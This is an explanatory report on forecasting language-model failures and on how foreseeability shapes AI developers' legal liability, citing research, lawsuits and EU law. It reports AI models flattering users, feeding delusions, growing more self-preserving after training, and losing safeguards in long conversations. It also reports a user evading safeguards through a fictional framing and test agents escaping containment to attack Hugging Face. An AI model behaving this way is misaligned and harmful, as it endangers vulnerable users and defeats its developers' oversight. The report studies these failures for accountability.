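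Leading language models did badly when simply asked to predict which failures would occur. On a set of possible failures, half of which had occurred, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

A more structured method did better. One model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the specific failure and misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that failure usually appears and how often the model being evaluated already shows it. This method was right 69.7% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always predicting the overall rate of about 22%.

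The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehaviour of any kind. The method is therefore better at predicting whether a dataset will do damage than what kind of damage it will do. Its practical benefit is also uncertain. When Chen and colleagues removed the suspicious examples from a real dataset, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but hardly any better in open conversation.

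In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one of 24 traits in a model and measured the effect on the other 23. Some results would be hard to guess. Training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience made it more concerned with self-preservation.

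Hunter and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's side effects from training was how the same training affected other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Instructing the model to show the trait gave 0.58, and asking Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects gave about 0.35. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from a trial run on a smaller model. The trial has to use the same training method, though, because the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated only 0.42 with those of training on examples. They tested few models and ran each combination once.

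It may be easier to predict which models are vulnerable. Vulnerability depends partly on a model's size, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned to begin with deteriorated more after training on insecure code. That finding needs some caution, because a score that starts high can drop further.

### Which mechanisms developers can forecast

Developers can forecast how often known failures will happen in ordinary chat, provided that the failures aren't very rare and people keep using the model in much the same way. These forecasts are usually within a factor of two of the actual rate, but they are occasionally so far off that a reassuring forecast shouldn't settle a release decision alone. Replayed conversations also give the model far fewer signs that it is being tested, which largely removes one known source of error.

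Replaying real conversations might also reveal some hidden faults. Suppose a model misbehaves a quarter of the time when a prompt asks for a coding format, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. Replaying 100,000 conversations would then produce about 25 failures, even if the developer had never thought to test that format. If only one conversation in a million contained the request, the replay would probably miss the fault.

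Failures in long conversations are partly predictable. Developers can measure how much a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, and the next model's safeguards will probably weaken too. But OpenAI's published forecasts average over conversations of all lengths, so they don't show how quickly this will happen. Researchers can describe how a user and a model have drawn each other toward a harmful state, but they can't yet forecast it.

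Forecasts of whether narrow training will cause broad damage now beat chance, though they are better at identifying a dangerous dataset than at predicting the specific failure it will cause. Failures under new conditions are the least predictable. Researchers can explain afterwards why a refusal learned in chat didn't carry over to tool use, or why a more persistent model got around a restriction. A developer can predict that some of the model's training won't carry over, but which part will fail, and how often, usually becomes clear only when somebody tries the model under those conditions.

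No method predicts which conversation will produce a failure. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model to forecast another model's behaviour on individual inputs, such as whether it would give the same answer again, but the tasks are reasoning problems, not safety failures. If a prompt has a 5% elicitation probability, even a perfect forecaster could predict only that the next reply has a 1 in 20 chance of being harmful.

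## Does calling a failure emergent change who is responsible?

A developer can know from a good forecast that a few dozen replies in 100,000 will encourage emotional reliance, without knowing which users will get them. Courts have long dealt with this kind of partial knowledge in negligence law, which makes people and companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. One test is whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected that kind of harm, even if not the exact event.

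In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned a boy. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected the explosion, but still held the Post Office responsible because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

A year later the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. Someone had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and a then-unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, although both would have caused burns.

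Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly a court describes it. Any developer could foresee that a chatbot will say something harmful, but not that it will convince a particular man that he is Jesus Christ. Lawyers will argue about descriptions in between, such as a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person's delusions over a long conversation.

Foreseeability doesn't settle whether a company was careless, since carmakers can foresee crashes. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

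B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that one chatbot reply in ten million leads to an injury costing $50,000, and the chatbot gives ten billion replies a year. The expected loss is $50 million. A safeguard that prevents half the injuries is worth $25 million, so leaving it out looks negligent if it costs $5 million and reasonable if it costs $100 million, counting the harmless requests it would block. The calculation needs a failure rate, but nobody has to know which replies will go wrong.

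### Calo's argument and Balkin's reply

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that emergent behaviour in robots could make the foreseeability test harder to apply. By emergent, Calo meant useful but unpredictable. Engineers often want such behaviour because a machine that finds its own way to do a task may find one that no person would have thought of. However, if a delivery robot injures a passer-by in a way nobody expected, there is a victim but perhaps nobody who intended the harm or should have foreseen it.

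It can also be hard to establish who had control. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a court can infer that the owner was negligent if the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. But when several robots from different makers treat a hospital patient, perhaps nobody has exclusive control.

Calo thought that courts might need some test other than foreseeability to assign liability, and that the law might rely more on keeping risk at a tolerable level, as environmental and financial regulation does, so the argument is not a defence for manufacturers. It applies only where a technology legitimately surprises everyone involved, which Calo thought especially likely when systems interact, as when pricing software listed a book on Amazon for $23.6 million.

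In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) rejected the idea that emergence is an essential quality of robotics. Balkin argued that emergence matters to lawyers because existing law has no easy answer to the injuries it causes, and that what seems important about a technology changes as people find new uses for it. Balkin agreed that these injuries may strain the usual idea of foreseeability. It is foreseeable that any new technology will cause some injury at some point, but the possible defendants, from the programmer to the owner, may not each be able to foresee how and when. The traditional solution is liability without fault, though Balkin warned that it could stifle innovation and may not suit criminal law.

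Both arguments are weaker for a chatbot such as ChatGPT than for the robots that Calo and Balkin had in mind. OpenAI trains the model, writes its system prompt, runs it on computers the company controls, monitors conversations and can withdraw a version within a day or so, as it did with the GPT-4o update, so there is much less doubt about who had control. The arguments are stronger for open models that strangers modify and for agents that several companies build together.

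Calo also mentioned an old analogy that fits deployed chatbots. The law may hold an owner responsible the second time a dog bites someone, because the first bite gave the owner notice. Similarly, a developer whose model has failed in some way thousands of times can hardly call the next failure of that kind a surprise.

Recent legal writing on language models is mostly about whether existing doctrines fit. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, describes plaintiffs applying familiar doctrines such as negligence and strict product liability to a new kind of harm. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as an open question whether courts can apply the usual design-defect analysis to language models.

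### What the plaintiffs allege

Plaintiffs usually make several claims at once, and showing that a failure was unpredictable helps the company more against some claims than others. The details vary by state, but the main claims are roughly these.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Does it help the company if nobody could have predicted the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care against a foreseeable kind of harm | Yes, if the whole kind of harm was unforeseeable |
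| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning | Yes, for the same reason |
| Design defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use | Less, because the test looks at the product more than at the company's conduct |
| Consumer deception | The company misled people about safety | Very little, and it may make confident safety claims look worse |

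The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had distributed a defective product, put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn of known dangers. In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also said that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

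The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks like the weakest part of that defence. A company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it, and OpenAI had also built safeguards for it. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary by Orlins, a public defender who is highly critical of OpenAI, summarises the parents' allegation that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. But OpenAI could still win the case if the court rejects its claim about foreseeability. It also argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was writing a character. Those arguments bear on whether the company took reasonable care and whether ChatGPT caused his death.

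*Lines v. OpenAI*, filed on July 1, 2026, depends more on what the company knew about one user. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o turned a manic episode into a weeks-long delusion and pushed him to attempt suicide. According to Reuters, he claims that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could be especially harmful to people with mental illness but neither adapted it for them nor warned them. He also claims that OpenAI knew about his condition because he had repeatedly told the chatbot about it. Whether that means the company knew is a difficult question, since an employee may never have seen those messages. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to direct people to help when they express intent to harm themselves.

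The allegations of individual knowledge are stronger in *Doe v. OpenAI*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes at length. The plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to harass her while it fed his delusions. By her account, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and an employee restored it the next day. She reported him in November, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. If she can prove this, the general unpredictability of language models will hardly matter, because people at OpenAI had been warned about this particular user.

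### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds large identical passages in the complaints and identifies deception as the main charge. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They treat sycophancy as a way to keep users engaged, much as earlier suits treated the design of social media.

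Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also call the harms foreseeable. Part of Arkansas's argument is that OpenAI's "leaders publicly acknowledged the risks" and that employees had repeatedly raised serious concerns, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders.

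Florida sued in June, arguing that OpenAI should have known what damage its chatbot would cause, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Texas followed on October 23.

California's suit deals most directly with emergence, although it concerns experimental models rather than a released chatbot. In July 2026, agents running on such models escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", removed safeguards for testing, and then missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI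 has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California thus uses unpredictability as an argument for liability. If a company knows it can't predict what a system will do, it has a reason to contain the system better. That seems right, but the state still has to prove that the containment was unreasonably weak, and these are allegations from one side. OpenAI has said it found nothing else close to the July incident.

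### Admissions as evidence

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, even where the hearsay rule would exclude the same statement from someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This helps people who sue OpenAI over such conversations, because the company itself described the kind of failure and when it can occur.

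The statement's value as evidence depends on its date. Adam Raine died four months before OpenAI published it, so it can't by itself prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. His parents could cite it to demand internal documents showing when OpenAI first noticed the problem. In *Doe*, much of the alleged harassment came after the statement, and the plaintiff alleges a risk of harm during "extended interactions", so it is much more direct evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk.

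In California, plaintiffs also can't use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, although the state's supreme court has held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If a company's blog post admits a weakness and announces improvements, lawyers could therefore argue about which parts a jury should see.

This gives companies a reason not to publish failure rates or forecast them before a release, because doing either creates a dated record of what they expected, which future plaintiffs could use. Staying silent protects a company only partly, since a plaintiff can also win by showing that it should have known, and outside researchers now publish much of the relevant evidence. Still, it would be bad if the most open developers faced the most liability. Courts could reduce that risk by treating careful measurement as evidence of reasonable care.

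### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an injury linked to ChatGPT was legally foreseeable. Most rulings have been procedural. A California court coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine*, in one proceeding. Five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involve deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, a federal judge ruled in April that the suit by the man's estate could continue alongside a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

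In some of these cases, the court may never decide whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. If the court agrees, the product liability claims would fail regardless of what the company knew. OpenAI made this argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, and it also denied liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats.

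The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a different chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward, and the case later settled. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because the ruling allowed the product theory without finally settling it. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and the ruling covered only claims about the app's design.

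Social media cases offer some further guidance. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube that rested on the design of their platforms rather than on what users posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. But a federal judge in New York dismissed claims about addiction to online gambling because New York's product liability law requires physical injury. That requirement could matter to people whose delusions caused them great distress but no bodily harm.

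### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some of these questions. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, counts as a product, so OpenAI's main argument in Florida would fail there. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. GPT-4o left ChatGPT too early for the directive to apply, but the directive would cover a new model released in January 2027 and might cover an older one after a substantial update.

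An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the person has shown to be likely. When deciding whether a product was defective, the court considers its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release.

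Foreseeability still matters in a narrower form, through what is often called the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own staff's ignorance of published research. The relevant period also includes the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control, which matters a great deal for a chatbot that the developer hosts and can update every day.

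A harder case is when a type of failure is known but impossible to find in a particular model. European courts faced a similar problem under the previous directive, from 1985. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew about the risk but had no test for infected blood. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could have identified the infected bags. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that burst because of a flaw too fine to detect.

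If courts follow that reasoning, a developer couldn't use the defence for a one-in-a-million failure of a familiar type just because its tests were too small to catch it. The defence would be more plausible for a new type of failure. Emergent misalignment might have qualified before 2025, when people asked to predict the result of training on insecure code did not expect it. Now that the research is public, a developer would have to argue that the specific hidden cue in its model was a separate, undiscoverable defect. The blood case suggests that argument could fail.

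Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026, but allows new exclusions only for specific categories of product and in the public interest. If Finland and Luxembourg keep theirs, a developer could be liable there for a defect that nobody could have found.

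### Releasing a model with a known kind of failure

OpenAI is right that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it would be unfair to judge a developer as if it could have foreseen each failure. OpenAI first used its long-running model with limited, monitored access, which is roughly what reasonable care involves when testing can't find everything. This approach is also close to the risk management that Calo expected the law to adopt.

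The argument doesn't cover failures that the developer knows about, such as the flattery that OpenAI left in place when it rolled back the GPT-4o update. That decision may have been reasonable, since every model has some known failures and a developer that waited for a perfect model would deprive people of something useful. But the developer should be able to defend the decision by showing what it knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected the ones it didn't take.
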